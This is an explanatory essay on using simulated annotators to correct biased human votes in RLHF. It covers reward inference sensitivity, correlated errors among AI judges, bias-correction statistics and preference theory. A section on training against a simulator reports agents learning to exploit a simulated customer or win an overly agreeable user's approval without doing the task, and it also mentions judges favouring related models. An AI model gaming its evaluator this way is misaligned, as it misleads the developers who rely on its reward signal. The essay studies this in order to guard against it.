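Suppose that 100 annotators all prefer answer B, but 70 of them choose A because of its confident tone. People who prefer A choose it 80% of the time, and people who prefer B choose A 70% of the time. A developer knows both rates and considers the two preferences equally likely at the start. If the annotators share one preference and err independently, Bayes' rule gives:

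odds in favour of B = (0.70/0.80)^70 × (0.30/0.20)^30 ≈ 17

The 30 votes for B outweigh the 70 for A. Now suppose that the rates come from a simulated annotator that underestimates the pull of A's tone. It gets the 80% right but puts the 70% at 40%:

odds in favour of A = (0.80/0.40)^70 × (0.20/0.60)^30 ≈ 5.7 million

The same votes now seem to prove the opposite. Smaller errors in the simulated rate do less harm:

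| Simulated rate of choosing A among people who prefer B | Conclusion from the same 100 votes |
|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 17 to 1 for B |
| 60% | 2 to 1 for B |
| 50% | 220 to 1 for A |
| 40% | 5.7 million to 1 for A |

The conclusion changes sides at just under 59%, so the simulator can be wrong by about 11 percentage points without reversing the ranking.

A careful developer might notice a problem. If annotators preferred A and chose it 80% of the time, 70 or fewer votes for A would be a 1-in-100 event, and a rate of 40% fits the votes far worse. But if a simulator put the two rates at 70% and 40%, the votes would match the first rate exactly and favour A by almost 100 million to 1.

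### How much damage can a small error do?

Errors much smaller than 30 percentage points can also lead to the wrong preference. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but slight mistakes about the person's plan could bring it below 99. A developer who kept the more accurate model would then have the one that is wrong about what the person wants. That model would also fail as soon as a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person carries on with the task.

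Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Their proof assumes that people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, and that an adversary decides where the model goes wrong. They also found a more natural example of the same failure.

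A small error in a simulator can matter a lot when a choice is rare. Suppose that people who prefer A choose B 1% of the time, and a simulator estimates the rate at 0.01%. The figures differ by less than one percentage point, but a single vote for B then counts 100 times as strongly against A as it should.

Hong and colleagues' other main result is more encouraging. The error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model if two conditions hold:

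- **The reward is identifiable.** Different rewards must lead to different behaviour.
- **The real and the modelled behaviour are both strongly log-concave.** Plotted against the reward, the logarithm of a choice's probability must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The data then have one best explanation, and other explanations fit clearly worse.

For a single pair of answers, the choice formula with β = 1 meets the second condition as long as the reward gap stays within limits. The curve bends by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing A. This is 0.25 when the answers are equally good, 0.045 when they are three units apart and 0.00005 when they are ten units apart. An error of one percentage point in the predicted vote share shifts the inferred gap by about 0.04 units when the votes split evenly and about 0.2 when they split 95 to 5. As the votes approach unanimity,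 the possible error in the gap grows without limit.

Hong and colleagues found support for their theory in simulated tasks and in data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They also warn against relying on the bound when its conditions fail. Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They analysed the standard models of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational one, and found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also expect every model of human behaviour to be misspecified to some degree. The two papers' findings are compatible because the proportional bound applies only when its conditions are met.

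A language model playing an annotator may not meet these conditions. The reward is identifiable only if the model's predictions change when the prompt describes a different preference, so a simulator that always picks the confident answer fails. Log-concavity would require the predictions to change smoothly as the described preference goes from slight to strong. When the models that Liu and colleagues tested on gambles reasoned in writing, their predictions jumped between 0% and 100%. This second condition also applies to the real annotators, whose votes can't show whether they meet it. No one appears to have tested a simulated annotator against either condition.

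A developer can get much of the protection by giving the language model a smaller job. Instead of supplying the whole annotator model, it could estimate only the lean towards one answer, which the developer then adds inside the choice formula:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + lean)

Here, an error of 0.3 in the lean changes the inferred gap for that pair by exactly 0.3. Ferrara and colleagues' bonus for a named attribute enters the formula in the same way, although they estimate it from votes. However, the formula can only describe errors that add to or subtract from the gap.

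### Errors that a fixed β doesn't make

A fixed β misses every bias that annotators share, but when a pair is fitted on its own, it can't turn a correct majority into a wrong answer. A simulator can do that by predicting a bias that annotators don't have, and this may vary from item to item. Bias detectors also vary in accuracy, and the correction by Horter and colleagues helped more with biases that their smaller detector identified more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.84). Nobody has measured the errors of simulated annotators bias by bias on ordinary chatbot answers.

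The simulator may also make the same mistakes as the model in training. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot and uses a copy of it as the bias detector. The chatbot wrongly states that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and an annotator who knows this is false votes for the other answer. The detector makes the same error as the chatbot, so it scores the vote as a mistake and gives less weight to the feedback that would be most useful for correcting the chatbot.

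Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A model grading another's answers tended to overrate weaker models, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

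Using another company's model is therefore a weak safeguard. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Each picked the right answer 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The usual formula for the effective number of judges, with n judges and an average correlation of ρ, is:

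n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So three judges that agree provide little more evidence than one. The errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

Errors also overlap between judges of different types. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these shared errors. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour student models related to them, and that this bias is hard to detect on subjective questions, which most need human votes.

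All of this evidence concerns AI judges and models answering questions. It applies fairly directly to bias detectors, but no study has measured whether a simulated annotator's errors about people match those of the model being trained.

### Why such errors are hard to find

A developer can read the choice formula but has to discover a simulator's assumptions by asking it questions. Contradictions in the answers reveal some errors without an answer key, because a model that accepts both a statement and its negation must be wrong at least once. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models share and uses them to calculate a minimum for their shared error. The method can't give a reliable maximum, because models that are consistently wrong in the same way produce no contradictions. For example, a simulator that always predicts that people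 will see through a confident tone would pass this check even if people often don't.

Testing on a fixed set of answers has limits too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied corrections that remove one bias from a reward model, such as its taste for long answers. They trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Each setting had four training runs:

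| Measure after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same and sycophancy did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only those measures would have missed the problem. In this experiment, correcting for length increased the confident tone that misleads annotators in the worked example.

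Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overshot. Their proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test set. Every score on the test set is identical in all four cases, even one that uses the true reward. Yet after training, one case is a clean success, one improves but gains another bias, one swaps one bias for another, and one is overcorrected. The scores can't distinguish these outcomes because training moves each model towards its own new answers, which the test set doesn't represent.

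The theorem covers only corrections that target one named feature. But a simulator that a developer has checked on existing answers has the same problem when the trained model starts to write different ones. The problem also predates simulators. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, including two where the drop appeared in the team's own re-tests.

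### When training exploits the simulator

If a developer uses a simulator once, to reinterpret votes that people have already cast, the model in training never interacts with the simulator and can exploit only the errors it left in the reward. A simulator that keeps responding throughout training gives the model more opportunities to exploit errors, because the model can learn which of the simulator's habits lead to higher reward.

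*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this effect in customer-service agents trained with a simulated customer. A program set the reward by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so the simulated customer's approval didn't count. The agents' reward still kept rising with the customer they trained on, while their performance with a different simulated customer peaked and then fell. Training with more varied simulators helped. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) argues that a simulated user who agrees too easily is another such weakness, since an agent could learn to win approval without doing the task.

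These agents learned from simulated users, who make requests, rather than from simulated annotators, who judge answers. The results make it plausible that a model would learn to exploit a simulated annotator, but a direct test would have to compare the simulated annotator's approval with real annotators' approval as training continues.

### The case for replacing β anyway

Developers already know that a fixed β is wrong, so a fair comparison sets the simulator's errors beside the formula's. If a developer applies the standard formula with β = 1 to the 100 votes, and considers only the possibilities that A is better by one unit or that B is, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the option chosen by e (about 2.7). A has 40 more votes than B, so the formula favours A by e^40, or more than 10^17 to 1. The bad simulator's odds of 5.7 million to 1 were also seriously wrong in the same direction,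 but the error was smaller because the simulator had captured part of the bias.

This fits what Chan and colleagues found, that an approximate model of a bias often works better than a Boltzmann-rational model. They add that approximate models only limit the damage. An observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

Steinhardt and Evans also show that a developer can benefit from merely allowing for a bias. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. A standard model treats her as rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to the task not being worth the effort to her. A second model allows for the possibility that she overvalues the present, without assuming that she does or how strongly. It never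 assigns a high probability to her not caring.

A simulator can also make a specific prediction about each pair, for example that 78% of annotators will choose A. If 55% do, the developer knows where to look for the fault and can change the prompt or train the simulator further, whereas with a fixed β the developer can change only one number.

Research on simulated users suggests that such improvement is possible. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how simulated customers differ from real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used recordings of real conversations to reduce such differences. Judges who didn't know the source took 80% of the improved simulator's conversations for human, compared with 47%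 of the original's. In a live study with 239 interactions, agents trained on the improved simulator's conversations completed tasks 23% more often than the baseline agents and took 45% fewer unwanted actions.

*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a small simulator trained on human conversations. In tests with nine other simulated users, agents that practised with this simulator did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. This is weaker evidence than a test with people, because all nine might have the same faults.

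In these studies, researchers could compare everything they wanted to imitate with recordings of people. But recordings don't show who prefers B, so the 70% and 40% simulator in the 100-vote example would pass any check based only on the share of votes. An item-by-item check tests the correction itself only where the developer has an answer key or similar evidence.

### When is the exchange a gain?

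If β = 1 and annotators lean towards A by 1.5 units on a single pair, using a fixed β amounts to assuming no lean, so the estimated reward gap is wrong by 1.5. A simulator does better if its estimate of the lean is between 0 and 3, and worse if it is outside that range. On a pair where annotators have no bias, any lean the simulator predicts adds error.

Over a whole dataset, the simulator has to remove more error than it adds. Suppose a fifth of the pairs have a lean of 1.5 and the rest have none. The average squared error with a fixed β is 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.45. If a simulator is exactly right on the biased pairs but predicts a false lean of 1 on all the others, its average is 0.8 × 1² = 0.8, which is worse than the formula. If the false leans are only 0.5, the average is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2, and the simulator is better. A developer who reports only how many biases a simulator caught therefore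 leaves out the error it added on unbiased pairs.

False leans mostly average out over many pairs if they are random, but not if they all count against confident answers. The exchange is safest when the simulator's remaining errors have little to do with features that the trained model can change, and when they differ from the trained model's own errors. A simulator with a different training history may share fewer of those errors, but the results on leading models show that a developer has to measure the overlap and can't infer it from which company made each model.

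The developer also has to examine the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues proved that this can show whether the bias was removed or moved to another feature, provided that the developer measures the true quality of the answers and every other feature the bias might have moved to. They recommend training from at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even then, a good result covers only the features that were measured. No published study appears to have applied all of these tests to a language model's correction of real annotators' votes.

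## Can real human labels catch and correct a simulator's errors?

A developer can check a simulated annotator by paying people to judge a small sample of pairs and comparing their choices with the simulator's. The average difference can then correct the simulator's results on a much larger set. Survey statisticians have long used this idea under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other statistics and to predictions from any machine-learning system. For an average, the formula is:

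corrected average = simulator's average on the large set + average of (human choice − simulator's choice) on the small set

Suppose a developer wants to know how often annotators choose the more confident of two answers. The simulator chooses it in 45% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs drawn the same way, the simulator again chooses it 45% of the time, but hurried annotators choose it 62% of the time. Adding this 17-point gap to the simulator's 45% on the 10,000 pairs gives a corrected figure of 62%.

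The annotators alone would have given the same 62% here, but the simulator corrects for luck in the small sample. If the 500 pairs happened to contain unusually strong confident answers, the annotators might choose those answers 65% of the time and the simulator 48%. The gap would still be 17 points, so the corrected figure would still be 62% rather than the annotators' 65%.

How much this helps depends on how often the simulator matches individual votes. The 95% confidence interval extends this far on each side of the estimate:

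1.96 × √(variance of (simulator − human) / 500 + variance of simulator / 10,000)

With the human votes alone, the margin of error in the example is 4.3 points. If the simulator disagrees with the annotators on 21% of pairs, the margin falls to 3.9, the same as using about 610 human votes and no simulator. If it disagrees on 35%, the margin rises to 5.1, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. The simulator helps only if it disagrees on less than about 25% of pairs, which is a hard standard to meet given how poorly language models predicted individual annotators' choices in earlier studies. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces the risk of a wider margin by automatically giving poor predictions less influence.

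### The correction follows the anchor

The method treats the labels in the small set, here called the anchor, as the truth. Replacing the hurried annotators with careful experts, who choose the confident answer 35% of the time, changes the result completely:

| Anchor | Anchor's share for the confident answer | Simulator's share | Gap | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried annotators | 62% | 45% | +17 | 62% |
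| Careful experts | 35% | 45% | −10 | 35% |

If the experts are right, the first correction made the simulator worse, moving it from 10 points away from the experts to 27. Correction therefore doesn't remove a bias that the anchor shares, and it adds that bias to a simulator that lacked it.

A developer with expert labels could also leave out the simulator, because the formula works with any cheap predictions, including hurried votes. Those votes average 62%, and the expert labels average 27 points lower, so the corrected figure is again 35%. A simulator is worth adding only if it follows the experts' choices more closely than the hurried votes do, or costs less.

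The method's guarantee holds however good or bad the simulator is, but only if the data meet certain conditions. In the method's basic form, the small and large sets must come from the same distribution, so a gap measured on last year's answers may not apply to answers from a newly trained model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. A developer who trains the simulator on 500 human votes needs different votes to measure its error.

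### Correcting the training signal

A developer can't tell from a corrected average which votes were wrong, and training needs a signal for each pair. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of correction to the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. In its setup, an AI judge labels many pairs and people label a few. A simulated annotator could replace the judge.

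Their first method, DB-DPO, modifies DPO. It calculates the loss on all the pairs the AI judge labelled. The judge also labels the pairs that people labelled, and the method calculates the loss on these twice, once with each set of labels. The difference estimates how far the judge's errors distort the loss, and the method subtracts it from the total. Pairs on which the judge and the people agree add nothing to this difference.

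The human-labelled pairs may come from an older model, so DB-DPO gives more weight to those that resemble the new data. If the model that wrote the new data is twice as likely as the older one to write each answer in a pair, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. When these probabilities are unknown, the developer has to estimate them.

The second method, DIPO, estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's, corrects that estimate with the human labels, and trains the model to increase the corrected estimate. It does not use the Bradley–Terry formula, and it requires new answers and new AI judgements at every training step.

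Both methods assume that human labels are the right target, that the two datasets share the same kinds of prompts, and that the human-labelled data cover the answers that matter. DB-DPO also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these and some technical conditions, Xia and colleagues proved that the reward lost by using DB-DPO shrinks as both datasets grow. The part of this loss due to limited human data depends on how often the judge and people disagree, divided by the number of human labels, so a judge that disagrees half as often needs half as many human labels. For DIPO, they proved that a version using the judge's exact probabilities can measure a fixed model's win rate as precisely as the data allow, if those probabilities approach people's real ones. Their bound for a model trained with DIPO includes a term for imperfect training, which may not shrink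 with more training steps.

They tested the methods on three tasks, building a different bias into the AI judge each time. The judge agreed with the target labels on only 63 to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a comparison text:

| Task | Bias built into the judge | Mixed labels, uncorrected | DB-DPO | Target labels throughout |
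|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Favours the first answer in close cases | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours longer summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favours text it would be likely to write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO recovered 29% to 55% of the performance lost to the biased labels. It gained 2.4 points on summaries even when only 5% of pairs had target labels. The dialogue gain is less certain, since each figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, which does not include variation between training runs. The comparisons also don't include a model trained on the 20% of target labels alone, so they don't show how much the biased labels contributed.

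These experiments used models in place of human labellers: a reward model for film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, for the other two tasks. Haiku also judged the results in the table for those two tasks. When an OpenAI model not used in training judged the summaries, DB-DPO still gained 2.2 points. DIPO gained 4.3 points according to Haiku but lost 0.6 according to the OpenAI model, a drop within the margin of error. Training towards one anchor's preferences can therefore fail to improve scores from a different judge.

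### Modelling the gap between people and a simulator

A developer may want to know why a simulator differs from people as well as by how much. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, introduce a model called Bridge for this purpose. Bridge assumes that human and AI ratings depend on the same underlying score, but that features such as length or tone shift the AI's ratings:

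AI score = a × human score + c₁ × length + c₂ × tone + …

To fit it, the developer first converts the AI's probability for each possible rating into a score, which for a two-way choice is the log-odds. The developer then regresses the human ratings on those scores and the features to estimate a and each c.

In the running example, the simulator's 45% corresponds to log-odds of −0.20 and the annotators' 62% to 0.49. If tone explains the whole difference and a = 1, the simulator underweights a confident tone by 0.69 relative to the annotators. For a new pair with the same contrast in tone, the correction raises a simulated probability of 70% to 82%. Unlike the correction to an average, this one adjusts individual predictions.

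Maia Polo and colleagues also derived confidence intervals and significance tests for each feature. They tested Bridge with six AI judges on two benchmarks, BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. It brought the judges' ratings closer to people's and made their probabilities more reliable. Even a version without features improved the predictions. Bridge can identify only the differences that the developer chose to include as features. Another neural network can supply the features instead, but the results are then harder to interpret.

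Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between AI and human ratings may reflect an AI bias, a human bias or a harmless difference, so a coefficient for tone doesn't show which ratings are wrong. They correct towards the human ratings because their goal is agreement with people. To correct annotators instead, a developer could replace the AI ratings with the annotators' votes and the human ratings with expert labels. The coefficient for tone would then estimate how tone biases the annotators' votes.

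### Tests for replacing annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose the alt-test to decide whether a model is good enough to replace an annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the excluded annotator does, and whether the excluded annotator agrees with them at least as well as the model does. The model beats that annotator if it does significantly better than the annotator's result minus a margin, which allows for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues used margins of 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

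On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed when given the right prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot conversations, as annotators do in RLHF. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the experts' majority on 68% of items.

Calderon and colleagues also proved that, for tasks with fixed categories, always giving the majority answer earns the highest possible score. That works for a model replacing a labelling panel, but a simulated annotator also has to reproduce the minority's choices.

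The alt-test also needs the same annotators to judge many of the same items, which is rare in large preference datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then compares agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the all-human ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passes if the test can rule out a loss larger than a margin:

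margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed the test, compared with 71 under the default prompt. One image dataset had known answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. On it, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

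The two tests behave differently when people disagree with one another. In the alt-test, inconsistent annotators make it hard to establish who agrees with them better, so models usually fail. In AltRA-Test, the margin grows with disagreement, so a useless model can pass. A model that gives random labels in the same proportions as people lowers agreement by two-thirds of its original value:

| Human agreement | Loss caused by random labels | Loss allowed |
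|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.080 |

Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is 0.2 or above, because random models began to pass in their simulations when it fell below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, which included images, video and speech, but it was 0.28 for the chatbot answers in MultiPref.

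Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with the annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who tended to make the same mistake. AltRA-Test accepted all of the more accurate models that shared this tendency and 91% of those that did not, so lacking the annotators' bias made a good model slightly less likely to pass.

Two variants of AltRA-Test come closer to testing whether a model can simulate human annotators. The first applies the test within each group of annotators. On a conversational safety dataset, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The second variant also fails models that raise agreement too much, as a model that always sides with the majority would. It needs far more data, since even with 300 items it accepted only 52% of simulated models that were exactly as noisy as people.

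### Where could better anchor labels come from?

Questions with known answers are the most reliable check on a simulator, and Horter and colleagues used some of these questions to calibrate their smaller bias detector. For other questions, developers have to improve the human judgements. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests several ways to do this but presents them as open questions.

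One way to make human labels more accurate is to give more weight to annotators who express more confidence, or less weight to those whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This would backfire if a confidently worded answer also made annotators surer of their choice. Another is to pool several annotators' judgements, but this can't remove a shared bias. If each annotator has a 62% chance of choosing the wrong answer, a majority of three will choose it 68% of the time. AISI also asks whether annotators should discuss their preferences first, and cites earlier research in which discussion had a large effect on a group's accuracy. Discussion could help when one person has noticed an error that the others missed, but a biased majority might persuade that person to give in.

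Giving annotators more time is the simplest option, but it only partly helped the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study, who had seen GPT-4's answers before doing their own research. This result suggests that careful annotators should form a view before they see an AI's verdict. AISI notes that people use their time best when they decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions, and asks whether they do this when they judge AI outputs.

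Developers can also change how annotators make or report their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* found that training people to follow a formula could improve the learned rewards, and it also tested two other methods. Participants learned the scoring of a simple delivery game, then compared short routes through it. In one experiment, the screen showed the quantity that the assumed formula uses, such as each route's total score. Showing this quantity brought choices closer to the formula and improved the learned rewards, but requires knowing the true rewards in advance.

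The other method changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards a formula based on the score within each route. This study had only nine people per group. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage one formula significantly moved people towards a different one. Developers would therefore have to test new wording before relying on it.

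Training had mixed results too. People who learned to compare total scores followed that formula more closely, but in the original game their choices produced worse rewards than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem with the formula. Following a formula also doesn't make an annotator well informed, so someone who follows it perfectly but believes a false medical claim will still choose the wrong answer.

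### A validation study for a simulated annotator

Before using a simulated annotator to correct votes, a developer needs to compare its labels with ordinary votes and with more reliable anchor labels on the same pairs. The comparison can start from the test outlined earlier, which varies features such as tone on questions with known answers, and add careful expert judgements on other questions. Some annotators should judge the same pairs twice, to show how predictable their choices are.

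The anchor labels let a developer measure the error rates used in Bayes' rule. If B is correct and annotators want correct answers, the share who vote for A shows how often people who prefer B choose A. In the earlier example with 100 votes, this rate was 70%, and an error of about 11 percentage points in the simulator's estimate could reverse the conclusion. Measuring a rate of 70% to within 11 points takes about 67 votes on separate pairs, and to within 5 points about 320. Measuring to within 5 points for five influences in each of four subjects therefore takes about 6,500 votes.

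Simulated labels might reduce the number of human labels a study needs, but they can't count as human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for that number, given the accuracy of the predictions, and warns that treating predictions as real labels makes a study too small.

On subjects and influences that the developer kept out of the simulator's training and prompts, the corrected votes should be closer to the anchor labels than the original votes are, and no less accurate on pairs where annotators had no bias. The correction should also beat simpler uses of the same anchor labels, such as training on them alone or using them to correct the votes directly.

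If the simulator passes, the developer can train a model on the corrected votes and then collect new anchor labels on that model's answers. Those labels have to come from people who did not supply the first set and cannot see the simulator's predictions. The developer should repeat this check as training continues.

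## Who decides which preferences are errors?

A developer who uses expert labels to correct hurried votes has already decided to treat the experts' choices as the standard. Every correction needs a standard, and the usual one is what the annotator would have chosen with more information, more time or more consistent reasoning.

These standards all give the same result for the Linda problem, because anyone who thinks it through will reach the same answer, whatever their tastes.

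Suppose a user has just lost their job, and annotators compare a warm, sympathetic reply with a brief list of next steps. Most choose the warm one as more helpful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. The votes look like a bias towards a pleasant tone if the developer meant actionable, but they are the feedback the developer wanted if it meant supportive. Asking the same annotators again would not reveal the misunderstanding, because people who read the word differently can each be consistent. A preference for brevity is just as ambiguous, since it may come from a tired annotator or from one who values the reader's time.

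### Is there a hidden preference to recover?

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences, which a bias can hide, and they try to learn what people would have expressed without the bias. Economists have a similar programme, which some call preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats each person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. But the economists who rely on this agent rarely explain how it reasons, or why its preferences would be coherent when the person's choices are not.

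In an experiment with coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Economists usually attribute this gap to people being more sensitive to losses than to gains. The gap seems irrational, because both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

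Some economists would correct such choices with a formula. Infante and colleagues describe a 2001 proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor whose unconscious patient once gave inconsistent survey answers about risky treatments. The doctor would estimate how much the patient overweighted losses and distorted probabilities, remove both effects, and calculate what the patient "really" wanted. Subtracting a lean of 1.5 for a confident tone works the same way. Both calculations assume that the influence they remove isn't part of what the person values.

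Better reasoning might not remove such influences either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on which dishes are most prominent, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has a perfect memory, perfect self-control, great intelligence and access to every published fact. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect SuperReasoner's chance of picking it. Nothing in the description implies that the effect would disappear, since knowing more facts about cake doesn't give anyone a reason to want it more or less. Similarly, an annotator with unlimited knowledge could still like warm replies.

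Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume they want to pay less, and the prices can be ranked without anyone's opinion. The Linda problem and factual medical questions are similar to the tariff case, but the warm reply is more like the mug.

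A later reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that purification needs no inner agent if it rests on structural rationality (roughly, coherence among a person's attitudes) rather than on a correct process of reasoning. This may answer the psychological objection, but it leaves the practical problem of deciding which preference is the error. A person who always valued the mug at $3.12 would be as coherent as one who always valued it at $7.12.

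Some responses in preference data may not reflect any preference. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored a routine exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the cases reflected no preference at all. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, which could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

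These 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common the problem is. In a broader comparison of near-identical exchanges, 20% of 683 pairs differed by 15 points or more. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether an exchange gave anyone a reason for a preference. Still, a simulated annotator could easily produce a "true" score for the greeting, and the developer would have no way to tell that it didn't reflect a real preference.

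### Discarding choices instead of correcting them

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge what is good for people without assuming hidden preferences. Roughly, they count option x as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They leave the two unranked if the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y. By this standard, an annotator who picks whichever of two replies appears first has expressed no usable preference between them.

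This rule could leave many options unranked, so Bernheim and Rangel also discard "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood the options. They might have failed to notice or remember something, or wrongly predicted the consequences. In one example, someone chooses x when they hear both options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, they may not have been able to read it, so the second choice is weak evidence of what they prefer. In another, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left. They don't want to be hit by a car, so the choices they make when they notice the traffic are a better guide to their preferences.

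Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that the person's other, non-suspect choices contradict. The mistake is in how the person understood the options, not in what they wanted. Bernheim and Rangel accept several kinds of evidence that a choice is suspect, including the person's statement that they overlooked something and a simple test of what they knew.

Neither paper is about training AI, but their arguments have different consequences for votes:

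| Vote | Following Infante and colleagues | Following Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the Linda problem wrong | Can be reversed, because a right answer exists | Can be discarded if the annotator misunderstood the options |
| Favours an answer with a false medical claim the annotator missed | The factual judgement can be corrected, but not how much the annotator cares about accuracy | Can be discarded in favour of votes on claims the annotator understood |
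| Favours the warm reply | Contains no demonstrable error | Stands |
| Favours whichever reply comes first | Neither choice is the true one | Both stand, and the replies remain unranked |

Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to substitute someone else's choices for a person's own only in extreme cases, such as severe dementia, where nearly all of the person's choices are suspect. A simulated annotator that supplies the "right" vote makes the same kind of substitution. One could argue for this when annotators compare mathematical proofs that none of them can follow, but it is much harder to justify when they compare condolence letters, which they can understand.

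Discarding votes is less intrusive than reversing them, but it can still let a minority win, as down-weighting can. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the warm reply over the brief one and a developer discards 60% of the votes for the warm reply as suspect, the brief reply wins by 30 to 28.

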